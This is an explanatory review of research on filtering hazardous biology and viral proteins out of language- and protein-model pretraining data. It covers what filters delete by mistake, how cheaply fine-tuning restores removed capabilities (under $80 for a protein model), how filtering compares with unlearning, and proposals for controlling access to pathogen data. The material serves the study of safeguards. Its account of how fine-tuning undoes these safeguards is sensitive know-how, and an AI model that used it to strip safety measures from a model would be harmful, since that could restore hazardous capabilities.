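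They explain the effect of model size with a simple linear model. Suppose the data mix several tasks whose inputs never overlap, and the model can store only *r* independent patterns. If the patterns have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, the lowest possible error is

σ²_{*r*+1} + … + σ²_ρ + noise.

For example, suppose the useful patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and a junk pattern has strength 2. A model with room for two patterns will store the stronger useful pattern and the junk. Omitting the weaker useful pattern adds an error of 1² = 1 on top of the noise. A model with room for three stores them all, so the junk adds no error. This explanation fits the experiments, but it holds only if the inputs alone distinguish junk from useful text. Mohri and colleagues expect false text that looks like good text to do lasting harm.

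Finally, Mohri and colleagues projected how much computing it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection to beat training on the RefinedWeb version. Two methods of extrapolation both gave about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest training runs, which they cite a forecast as putting at 10²⁹ by 2030. The projection is very uncertain because it extends a trend measured on at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. They expect quality filters to remain useful until training runs reach roughly 10³⁰ operations.

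### What this implies for hazard filters

A quality filter has failed if the model does better without it, but a hazard filter is meant to make the model worse at one subject. Mohri and colleagues measured average loss on general text, so their results don't show whether deleting hazardous documents removes hazardous knowledge. If anything, their finding that large models learn from almost any text supports the assumption behind hazard filters, that deleting a document can keep a model from learning what it contains.

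Their results suggest that wrongly deleting documents will harm models' other abilities more in future. If even shuffled web pages are worth keeping, so are 30 million harmless documents. In most of the experiments in the first table, the researchers could replace deleted text with other text, but a developer that has already used all the available text can only repeat what is left, which teaches a model less than new text does.

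Hazard filtering would also be harder if developers gave up quality filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained on web text that had already been strictly filtered for quality. The unfiltered collection is nearly 50 times larger, so a hazard filter with the same recall would probably miss many more documents. Much of the additional text would be badly formatted or garbled, and a classifier trained on clean documents might not recognize a scrambled copy of a scientific paper. The shuffled-word experiment suggests that a large model could still learn something from such a copy, though it measured only average loss, not whether models learned specific facts.

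### The harmless cases that averages miss

Feldman's theory of rare examples explains why a filter could do real damage without noticeably lowering a benchmark score. In the earlier example with 10,000 groups, suppose a hazard filter deleted everything about 40 harmless rare groups. Accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little for a test of 10,000 questions to detect, but the model could only guess about those 40 groups.

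Harmless groups are most at risk when they share vocabulary with the forget domain, as uncommon infections and immune disorders do. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms from their list, including haemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and often fatal overreaction of the immune system. Their strong filter would delete a page about this disease if it contained one more listed term, such as "immunosuppressive therapies", which is also in the sample. A corpus may have only a few pages about a rare disease, so the filter could easily delete them all, whereas many of the thousands of pages about diabetes would survive.

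Adding the classifier doesn't solve this problem, at least at the cautious setting O'Brien and colleagues used. They reproduce 12 documents that the weak filter removed in annealing, two chosen at random from each of six sources. Half are about ordinary medicine:

- a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease
- a study of blood cells in patients with hepatitis B
- a report on lung transplant rejection
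- an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics
- advice on analysing proteins in prostate cancer
- an explanation of how chemists might improve amoxicillin

None of the 12 is about making a weapon, and they show that the filter deleted text that doctors and patients could use. They aren't representative of everything the filter removed, because most of the deleted documents came from a single collection of scientific papers.

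The benchmarks in these studies were poorly suited to finding such losses. O'Brien and colleagues tested nearby knowledge with school and college biology, leaving out virology and medical genetics because both overlap heavily with the hazardous questions. This keeps the measurement clean, but it also excludes the subjects in which a filter is most likely to delete useful knowledge. Their claim that filtering caused no net loss covers only "non-bio capabilities". In Rathi and Radford's experiment, medicine was the forget domain, so losing even a fact about a harmless rare disease counted as a success.

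Filtering can do more than leave a gap, because it can also change the balance between true and false statements. Mohri and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model that answers a question by a weighted vote among similar training examples. Let *p* be the share of the vote for the right answer before filtering, *c* the share of right examples that the filter keeps and *w* the share of wrong examples that it keeps. After filtering, the right answer's share becomes

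*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *w*/*c*).

Suppose 90 percent of the training examples about some disease give the right answer. A filter that looks for technical terms might keep only 20 percent of the right examples, because many are scientific papers, and 80 percent of the wrong ones, because many are informal posts. The share of examples with the right answer would then fall from 90 to 69 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured this effect for a hazard filter, but a filter could plausibly make a model confidently wrong about a disease in this way.

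Filters can also remove some people's writing more than others'. Mohri and colleagues' English filter kept only 28 percent of the web text, so most of what it discarded was presumably in other languages. Similar filters might also remove dialects that differ from standard English, though Mohri and colleagues didn't test for that. The discarded text was useful to large models even when measured by their loss on English text, but that doesn't measure how much worse filtering made the models for speakers of other languages.

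Hazard filters can have a similar bias. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, which they suspect is why it wrongly removed some translation exercises, including a set of French sentences about vector graphics and drought monitoring. They also list cultural bias among the known problems with filtering, citing studies that mostly concern toxic text, such as "Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices". Toxicity filters have to judge tone and slang, so they may be more prone to cultural bias than a filter for technical biology. But a biology classifier trained mainly on scientific papers in English could still make more mistakes on a health leaflet in another language.

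A developer could look for these losses directly by sampling the deleted documents and asking specialists to pick out the harmless ones and write questions that those documents answer. Comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model on these questions would show what knowledge the filtered model lost through the filter's mistakes. The sample should include rare subjects and several languages, because a purely random one would again consist mostly of common cases.

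### Two versions of one model

Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and reserve a fully capable one for vetted users who have a good reason to use the deleted knowledge. Because filtering matters most early in training, they conclude that the company could add the deleted material back later at reasonable cost instead of training the second model from scratch.

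Shilov and colleagues prefer to get both versions from one training run, using their erasable parameters. Vetted users would get the full model, and everyone else would get the model with those parameters erased. They cite evidence that a model may learn less from material added after pretraining than from the same material during pretraining. If so, Rathi and Radford's second model might be a weaker research assistant than one trained on everything from the start. But Shilov and colleagues' own full model was poor at biology unless they accepted a less thorough erasure.

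Either way, the company would have to decide who qualifies to use the full model and protect that model from theft. It could publish the parameters of only the filtered version.

Two versions of the model would help a vaccine laboratory more than a patient with a rare immune disorder, who is unlikely to apply for special access. A search tool might help the patient more, since a filtered model can still use a passage in its input. But the patient would then depend on the tool finding the right page and the model interpreting it correctly with no training data on the disease.

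## 2026: protein models trained without viral proteins

Most of the language-model experiments leave some doubt about how well the filter worked, because nobody had a complete list of the documents in the forget domain. Protein databases mostly avoid this problem, since they record which organism each protein comes from. Researchers can delete every protein labelled as viral, retrain the model and see what it can still predict about viruses.

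A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. In the ESM family of models, the training procedure hides some of the letters, and the model predicts them from the letters on both sides. To predict them well, the model has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together, and in doing so it also learns something about how proteins fold and which mutations damage them. Loss is defined as it is for text, so a model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would have a loss of ln 20, or 3.00 nats.

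According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers typically publish the parameters of specialised biological models and have sometimes cited filtering to justify doing so. These models are also fairly small, so researchers can train them from scratch at several sizes, which makes filtering easier to test in them than in a large chatbot.

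### What earlier exclusions could not show

The developers of two well-known biological models left viral data out of training. For its protein model ESM3-open, EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses, as well as some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and people.

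Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that both models did poorly on tests involving viruses. But this doesn't prove that the filter caused the poor scores. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM models that did train on viral proteins are also less reliable on them, apparently because viruses make up so little of the data. To measure the effect of excluding data, researchers need an otherwise identical model trained with that data included.

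ESM3-open's developers reported that the exclusion made its predictions about viral mutations substantially worse and barely affected its predictions about other proteins. The result came from one model at one size, and nobody had tested how easily fine-tuning could undo the effect. Researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved its predictions about human viruses, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

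### Four filters and five sizes

In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* provided the missing comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained 23 models of the widely used ESM-2 design in five sizes (8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters). At each size, they trained one model on a full corpus of about 49.5 million protein entries and others on filtered versions. Each filter in the table removes everything the one above it removes, and more.

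| What the filter removes | Entries removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from human-infecting viruses | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar non-viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The widest filter deliberately deletes more than four non-viral proteins for every viral one, because a model might learn about a viral protein from a similar protein in another organism. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models only on the unfiltered data and on the data left by the two widest filters.

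They tested the models on three tasks:

- **Filling in hidden amino acids.** The model predicts each hidden letter of a protein it has not trained on, and the score is its loss.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** The model ranks mutations by how harmful they should be, and the score is the rank correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements.
- **Predicting contacts.** A simple classifier uses the model's internal states to predict which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds.

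### A larger effect in larger models

Removing all viral proteins barely raised the loss of the smallest models but clearly raised that of the largest. The third column shows how much further the loss rose when the filter also removed similar non-viral proteins.

| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Further rise with the widest filter (nats) | Change in correlation on viral mutations |
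|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The changes in the last column are statistically significant only for the two largest models. In models with 150 million or more parameters, the precision of contact prediction on viral proteins fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

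The gap grew because the unfiltered models improved faster, as in the experiments with language models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. Larger filtered models were therefore still better at this task than smaller ones. On non-viral mutations, the correlation rose by about 0.23 for both kinds of model.

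Filtering also left a good deal of ability in place. On a larger sample of viral proteins, the unfiltered 650-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.19 nats, and the model with the widest filter had a loss of about 2.34. These correspond to giving the correct amino acid a typical probability of 11.2 and 9.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for an even guess. Measured in nats, about four-fifths of the advantage over guessing survived. (The share would be somewhat lower against a guess that took account of how common each amino acid is.)

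Removing all viral proteins changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, and non-viral contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models. On average, these models evidently learn little about other proteins from viral ones, whereas language models had learned some medicine and chemistry from biology articles.

The widest filter could still do damage that barely changes the average. The similar non-viral proteins it removes make up about 4 percent of the corpus. If they are equally common in the test sample, a rise of 0.1 nats on those proteins would raise the average by only 0.004 nats. Anyone who wants to use the widest filter should test those proteins separately.

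### Where the loss was concentrated

Wider filters gave diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much (0.161 nats compared with 0.102).

The make-up of the test set helps explain this. Human-infecting viruses made up about 43 percent of the viral test sequences but only 13 percent of the viral entries in the corpus, so the average gives extra weight to the proteins that even the narrowest filter removes. If the test set had the same mix of viruses as the corpus, the wider filters would probably have a larger relative advantage.

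The effect was also very uneven among viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, one virus family accounted for about 78 percent of the rise in loss across families with at least 20 test sequences. It was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that predictions about mutations had become worse. The unfiltered models performed better on this family than on any other, so removing viral proteins could reduce performance on it more.

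At 650 million parameters, the corresponding rise was 0.07 nats for most of the viruses on government biosecurity control lists, compared with 0.36 for other human-infecting viruses. A large average effect on viral proteins therefore doesn't guarantee a large effect on the viruses that prompted the filter. ESM-2 models are already relatively weak on viral proteins, and a model that was stronger on the listed viruses might lose more when trained without them.

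### What the models could infer from other proteins

Deleting one group of viruses from the training data would achieve little if a model could infer that group from the others. To test this, the researchers examined 650-million-parameter models trained without only some of the virus families. Loss rose mainly on the removed families and changed little on the retained ones. It appeared to rise on some retained families, but most of these had few test sequences, so their averages are unreliable.

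These models evidently needed data from a family to predict its proteins well. In terms of the earlier example with two directions, different families of viruses overlap too little for data from one to replace data from another. This helps a developer who knows exactly which families to remove, but it also means that the filter will do almost nothing about a dangerous family the developer forgets to include.

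Removing similar proteins from other organisms as well as the viral proteins raised the loss on viral proteins by another 0.086 nats in the largest model, half as much again as removing the viral proteins alone. The model had probably been learning about viral proteins from their non-viral relatives. This extra effect was negligible in the smallest models and grew with each increase in model size, so larger models may be better at using the related data that a narrow filter leaves in.

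The models could also regain some ability to predict the effects of viral mutations without any viral data. The researchers took the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of 16 viral experiments, the same training closed 33 percent of the gap.

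The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead, compared with about 0.116 before, so the filtered model's gain doesn't show that it had reconstructed the missing viral proteins. Most of the gain probably came from learning how mutations affect proteins in general, which also applies to viral proteins. The filter had harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it performs its biological function, which fits the idea that some rules carry over from other proteins better than others.

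The gain still matters for a safeguard, though, because a safeguard's success depends on what the filtered model can do. Permitted data can therefore make a filter less effective even if that data contains none of the removed material.

Filtered models can still recognize viral proteins as a category. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* reports that a simple boundary separates viral from cellular proteins in the internal states of ESM3-open, even though the model was trained without viral proteins. Rathi and Radford found a similar result for medical words in filtered language models. A developer might use this separation to help screen requests involving viruses, but only while the model runs on the developer's own computers.

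### Recovery for less than 80 dollars

When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, average performance returned to that of the unfiltered models. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids cost the most, at $47 to $79 of computing, which is less than half a percent of the computing used in its original training. Smaller models cost less to restore. Larger models learned more from the same amount of fine-tuning, but they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

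Recovery slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats at 650 million parameters. This was a larger change than filtering had caused, but far smaller than the improvement on viruses. After the average score had recovered, the model still scored lower than the unfiltered model on some individual mutation experiments.

The price doesn't include the work of finding and preparing the data, or the expertise needed to train a model. Maiwald and colleagues consider it reasonable to ignore the cost of protein data because most of it is already public. They withheld their models, the removed data and the fine-tuning code. Several AI Security Institute staff worked on the study, and the institute describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning."

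The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller effects. The models also trained for less time than the public ESM-2 models, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, which suggests that a full-length run would show a larger effect. All the models share one design, and nobody has checked how well filtering works for protein models that look up related sequences when making a prediction. It may work less well for those, as it did for language models in open-book tests.

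The three tasks are also only proxies for harm, and no benchmark yet converts their scores into a level of risk. The low price of restoring the capability is strong evidence that this safeguard is easy to remove, but it doesn't show how dangerous the restored model would be.

### Restricting the data and the models

Since anyone with the right data can easily restore what the filter removed, Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to that data or to the models themselves. They find their results encouraging for data controls because, if a model can't readily infer one family of viruses from the rest, it will be hard to teach the model about that family without the data on it.

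Bloomfield and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, propose sorting biological data into five levels. The vast majority would stay unrestricted at level 0. Higher levels would cover data likely to teach a model progressively more worrying things about viruses, from general patterns in their genomes up to measurements of traits such as transmissibility in enhanced variants. At the lower restricted levels, data providers would log and monitor access. At the top two, approved researchers would run their programs in a secure computing facility and take out only checked results.

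In the United States, an independent board of experts would write the rules, which would bind private laboratories as well as government-funded ones. Scientists would be guaranteed decisions by a deadline and could appeal against them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related proposal in *Science*, also favours restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data, with regular reviews.

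Developers currently have to guess what to leave out, according to Jassi Pannu, who worked on the proposals, in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Pannu adds that others can fine-tune a filtered model on whatever remains online. The protein experiments make this guessing look like a more serious problem, because a model keeps its ability on any family the developer fails to exclude.

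However, the five-level system would apply only to newly created data, so it wouldn't stop anyone from repeating the 80-dollar recovery, which relied on sequences that were already public. It would help by keeping future, more informative data, such as new laboratory measurements, from spreading in the same way.

The proposal also assumes that a capability depends on closely related data. The protein results support this for filling in amino acids across different families of viruses, but the gain on viral mutations came from measurements of non-viral proteins, which would be unrestricted at level 0. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels would need revision if models can generalize well enough from limited kinds of data, and they call for systematic experiments on the effects of including or excluding particular datasets.

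Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That exception would have to take effect quickly, since researchers need the data most before anyone is sure how serious the outbreak is.

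Controls on models would work alongside controls on data. NTI's *A framework for managed access to biological AI tools* recommends matching access to the level of risk and letting verified users reach a tool through a supervised online service. Users would not have the model's parameters, so they couldn't fine-tune it themselves. But the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that such safeguards may fail if AI agents can recreate an unreleased tool from limited public information. The more easily agents can do that, the more protection will depend on who can obtain the training data.

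## 2025 to 2026: how much further training brings the capability back

Fine-tuning restored the capability of the largest filtered protein model for less than 80 dollars of computing. Results for language models vary far more. One filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart after about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, while others were still behind after 305 million. These results can all be right, because the researchers used different tests to decide when a model had caught up, and their filtered models started out behind by different amounts.

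### Two finishing lines

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune a filtered model on the forget domain until it matches an unfiltered one. Most teams have compared the models' loss on held-out text, but O'Brien and colleagues compared the models' exam scores.

Fine-tuning usually improves a model's loss on medical text more easily than its answers to exam questions, because much of a medical article can be predicted without knowing medicine. Medical articles have standard headings, stock phrases about how patients entered the study, and a fixed way of reporting statistics. A model that has read few of them can lower its loss quickly by learning these conventions. To answer an exam question, it needs a particular fact, which a short course of fine-tuning may not include.

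Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their models on medical articles until the loss on other medical articles matched the unfiltered model's, then checked how well the models predicted the correct answers to medical questions. Their document-filtered model with 521 million parameters matched the unfiltered model's text loss after 120,000 tokens, but the gap on correct answers did not shrink. Its loss on those answers was 1.37 nats above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 nats above it afterwards. This means it typically gave each token of a correct answer about 25 percent of the probability that the unfiltered model did before fine-tuning, and about 21 percent afterwards.

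Some of that decline is probably unrelated to medicine. The same fine-tuning also raised the model's loss by 0.24 nats on biology answers and 0.09 nats on general ones, perhaps because the model had shifted towards writing articles instead of answering questions. Even allowing for this, there is little sign that the model had learned the medical answers.

An exam score is a more direct measure than loss of what a safeguard should prevent, because someone who wants help needs correct answers rather than convincing prose. But most teams' models are too small to do well on exams, so they use loss instead.

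### Models that stayed behind

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, a longer attack than any they found in earlier work on comparable safeguards. When they stopped, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model. The 305 million tokens are therefore not the amount needed to recover the lost performance, although *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes them that way.

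Fine-tuning the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a comparison, left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The knowledge had evidently survived circuit breaking, while the filtered models apparently had no comparable knowledge to recover. Companies routinely fine-tune downloaded models on their own documents, so they could remove circuit breaking by accident.

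Adding other safeguards to filtering made little difference to relearning. Circuit breaking and pretraining on papers rewritten to contain false biology may each have slowed it slightly.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that their results cover only the attacks they tried, and that a different attack might recover more of the capability. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that a model can be completely independent of the deleted data and still relearn it quickly.

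### Filtering compared with unlearning

Rathi and Radford measured how much further training models needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical text. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal states. Among models with 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed the fewest tokens. Filtering out whole documents protected the model only slightly better, requiring 1.5 times as many tokens, while loss masking required 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many.

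The unlearned model looked by far the safest before fine-tuning. Its loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal, but most of the difference disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps.

Shilov and colleagues ran a similar test on models with 254 million parameters, using biology articles from Wikipedia. The unlearned model matched the unfiltered model's loss after 13 million tokens of biology. The model trained without biology articles took 85 million, and the one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science articles took 92 million. Their own method, which confines biology knowledge to parameters that the developer then erases, also took 92 million.

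These amounts are large for a corpus with only about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered model had to train on 62 percent as much biology as the filter had deleted, as one would expect if it was learning the subject more or less from scratch.

### Training against the subject

A filter only withholds text. Glarou and Jaggi also used some of the deleted text to make the model worse at medicine while it was still in pretraining. They trained on the filtered corpus in the usual way, but every so often inserted a step that pushed the model away from predicting medical documents correctly. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

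ordinary step: θ → θ − η · (gradient of the loss on permitted text)

suppression step: θ → θ + *c*η · (gradient of the loss on medical text)

Here θ is the model's parameters, η is the step size, and *c* is the strength of the suppression. The gradient lists how the loss changes as each parameter increases, so subtracting it lowers the loss and adding it raises the loss. The suppression steps added about 2 percent to the cost of training.

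The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles it took to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles.

| Parameters | Document filter | Filter, then unlearning | Token removal | Filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

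In the largest model, restoring the capability took about twenty times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone, but in the smallest it took only three times as many. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and stricter token removal for the largest model, so the last row isn't exactly comparable with the others.

Suppression seems to work because it happens during pretraining. Applying the same kind of step to a finished filtered model made relearning take only about 5 percent more tokens. It is unknown why the timing matters so much. Suppression that began later gave more protection than suppression from the start, but it also did more damage to the 521-million-parameter model's biology capability.

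The size of the starting gap also poorly predicts how long protection lasts in another comparison. With two versions of suppression, the smallest model's loss on medical articles started 0.47 and 10.99 nats above the unfiltered model's, but both versions took about 1.6 times as many tokens to recover as the model with filtering alone.

Suppression moderately weakened other abilities. At one billion parameters, it raised the loss on biology exam answers to 0.59 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. It barely changed the loss on general text.

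Even at twenty times the amount, the 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, or roughly the text of 20 novels. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models, suppression kept the loss on medical answers higher than document filtering did, but by the end it had no advantage over token removal. They pretrained each model only once, so chance could have affected the comparison.

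### Why the results differ so much

According to *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, the models in Rathi and Radford's experiments regained the capability after further training on less than 0.2 percent as many tokens as they were pretrained on. For the largest model, pretrained on about 36 billion tokens, that is at most 73 million. The next table compares the main experiments.

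| Experiment | Finishing line | Starting gap | Tokens needed | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1.03 billion parameters, document filter | Text loss | 0.21 nats | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| The same with suppression | Text loss | 8.04 nats | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine, 1.8 billion | Text loss | 30-fold to 7,000-fold compute slowdown | Under 73 million | Under 0.2% |
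| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million, document filters | Text loss | 20-fold to 25-fold compute slowdown | 85 to 92 million | 2.3% to 2.5% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology, 6.9 billion | Exam scores | 8 to 12 points | Over 305 million | Over 0.055% |

The studies define recovery differently, which can explain much of the gap between the first row and the last. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, text loss recovered but exam answers didn't. Nobody has measured how many tokens those models would need to recover on the exams, or how soon O'Brien and colleagues' models matched the unfiltered model's loss on biology papers.

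But Shilov and colleagues also used text loss, and their models needed hundreds of times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's. Model size can't explain the difference, because Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter model was slightly smaller than Shilov and colleagues' and recovered after 0.12 million tokens, while Shilov and colleagues' needed at least 85 million.

A plausible explanation is how closely the pretraining text matched the test text. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages and tested them on journal articles. Fine-tuning on journal articles taught the filtered model a style that the unfiltered model had seldom seen, and this alone may have been enough to close a gap of 0.21 nats. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia throughout, so their filtered models had already been trained on the style and had only the biology left to learn. This is conjecture,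 but it fits the finding that Glarou and Jaggi's model did not improve on medical answers. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning a filtered model on economics articles and checking whether its loss on medical articles also falls.

The teams' results also differ on how much a stricter filter helps. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovering the capability took almost nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's, it took about twice as many. Shilov and colleagues gained only 8 percent by deleting three neighbouring subjects along with biology. Some of these differences may come from how thoroughly each team searched for the fastest attack. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which stronger attacks greatly reduced the durability that other teams had reported.

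### What the permitted data has already taught

Recovery should also be faster when the permitted data has taught the model part of what it lacks. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* reports a controlled test of this with chess. The researchers trained models on records of games, but left out the training signal for every reply to check, the situation in which a player's king is under attack and only certain moves are legal. When they restored the signal late in training, the models learned to reply legally with less than 1 percent of the tokens that a new model would have needed. (Counting a short warm-up on other data, it was 3 to 7.5 percent.)

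They then trained the same models on a scrambled rule, which replaced each correct reply with an arbitrary but consistent alternative. New models learned the real rule and the scrambled one about equally fast. The models already trained on the rest of chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one. They had evidently learned much of what the real rule requires from ordinary play, so their head start was not just a general ability to learn faster.

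Fine-tuning might likewise restore skills that resemble permitted work much sooner than it restores arbitrary facts. If so, a single recovery figure for a whole subject would obscure large differences within it. No published experiment has measured the recovery of skills and facts separately for hazardous knowledge in a language model.

### Whether larger models recover more cheaply

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover the capability. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover it, and they note that this disagrees with Rathi and Radford's result.

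Much of the difference between the two results may arise because each team measured the tokens needed for recovery as a share of its original training text. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. If models of all sizes needed the same number of tokens to recover, the share would fall tenfold with each tenfold increase in model size in the first experiment and stay constant in the second.

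Glarou and Jaggi also used about 20 tokens per parameter, and their results show that the share can be misleading. With document filtering, the share fell almost twelvefold between the smallest model and the largest, from 0.0058 to 0.0005 percent, but the number of tokens fell only from 0.13 to 0.10 million. With suppression, the share fell from 0.017 to 0.010 percent even though the number of tokens rose fivefold.

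The number of tokens needed to recover the capability may really rise with model size in some cases and fall in others, because larger models learn more from each token but may also start further behind, as the larger protein models did. Glarou and Jaggi's two largest document-filtered models had similar starting gaps of 0.23 and 0.21 nats, so the larger one did not start further behind.

Maiwald and colleagues reported how many computing operations it took to recover the capability. Assuming six operations per parameter for each token, this is roughly 0.3 to 0.5 billion tokens for the 150-million-parameter model, 1.1 billion for the 650-million-parameter model, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion for the 3-billion-parameter model. The number of tokens clearly rose between the first two sizes, but the range for the largest model is too wide to show whether it kept rising.

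The chess study found a pattern in how the cost falls as a model improves. Let *p* be the score of a model at the same stage of training that never lost the training signal, and *p*\* the score that counts as recovery. Once *p* exceeds *p*\*, the number of tokens needed falls about tenfold for each unit of

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*\*/(1 − *p*\*)).

With *p*\* at 60 percent, for example, the further training needed to restore the capability falls roughly tenfold as *p* rises from 60 to 80 percent. The researchers found about the same drop for facts in web text and a smaller one, about fourfold, for text descriptions of molecules.

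This formula assumes a fixed target level of capability, which is also what matters to someone who wants a certain level of help from a model. Reaching that level should take less further training as models improve, even if full recovery takes more. The evidence comes from narrow skills, though, and may not apply to a task that combines many of them.

### Whether the cost of data protects a model

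Computing power is not much of an obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands more at little extra cost.

They expect good data to be the main bottleneck. Based on the $200,000 cost of WMDP, they suggest that collecting similar training text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert work. But the $200,000 also paid for thousands of exam questions in three subjects, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the text alone.

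The argument is strongest for knowledge that is unpublished, or scattered through papers in which only a specialist would recognize it. It fails when the data are public and already organized, as they were for the viral proteins and are for medicine, where an attacker would pay for little more than computing.

The amount of text an attacker needs depends on what level of performance counts as recovering the capability. 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, or one novel. 300 million tokens would fill about 3,000 novels, and that much good text on a narrow hazardous subject may not exist. If one novel's worth of text could restore a dangerous ability, the need to find data would offer almost no protection. Glarou and Jaggi's results on exam answers suggest that so little text would not be enough, at least for factual knowledge.

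The need for training data also protects an open-weight model only until someone assembles that data. After that, anyone can copy the dataset or the restored model. Experts are best able to choose the right documents, but they need the model's help least. Filtering should therefore hinder novices more, unless an expert shares the dataset or model with them.
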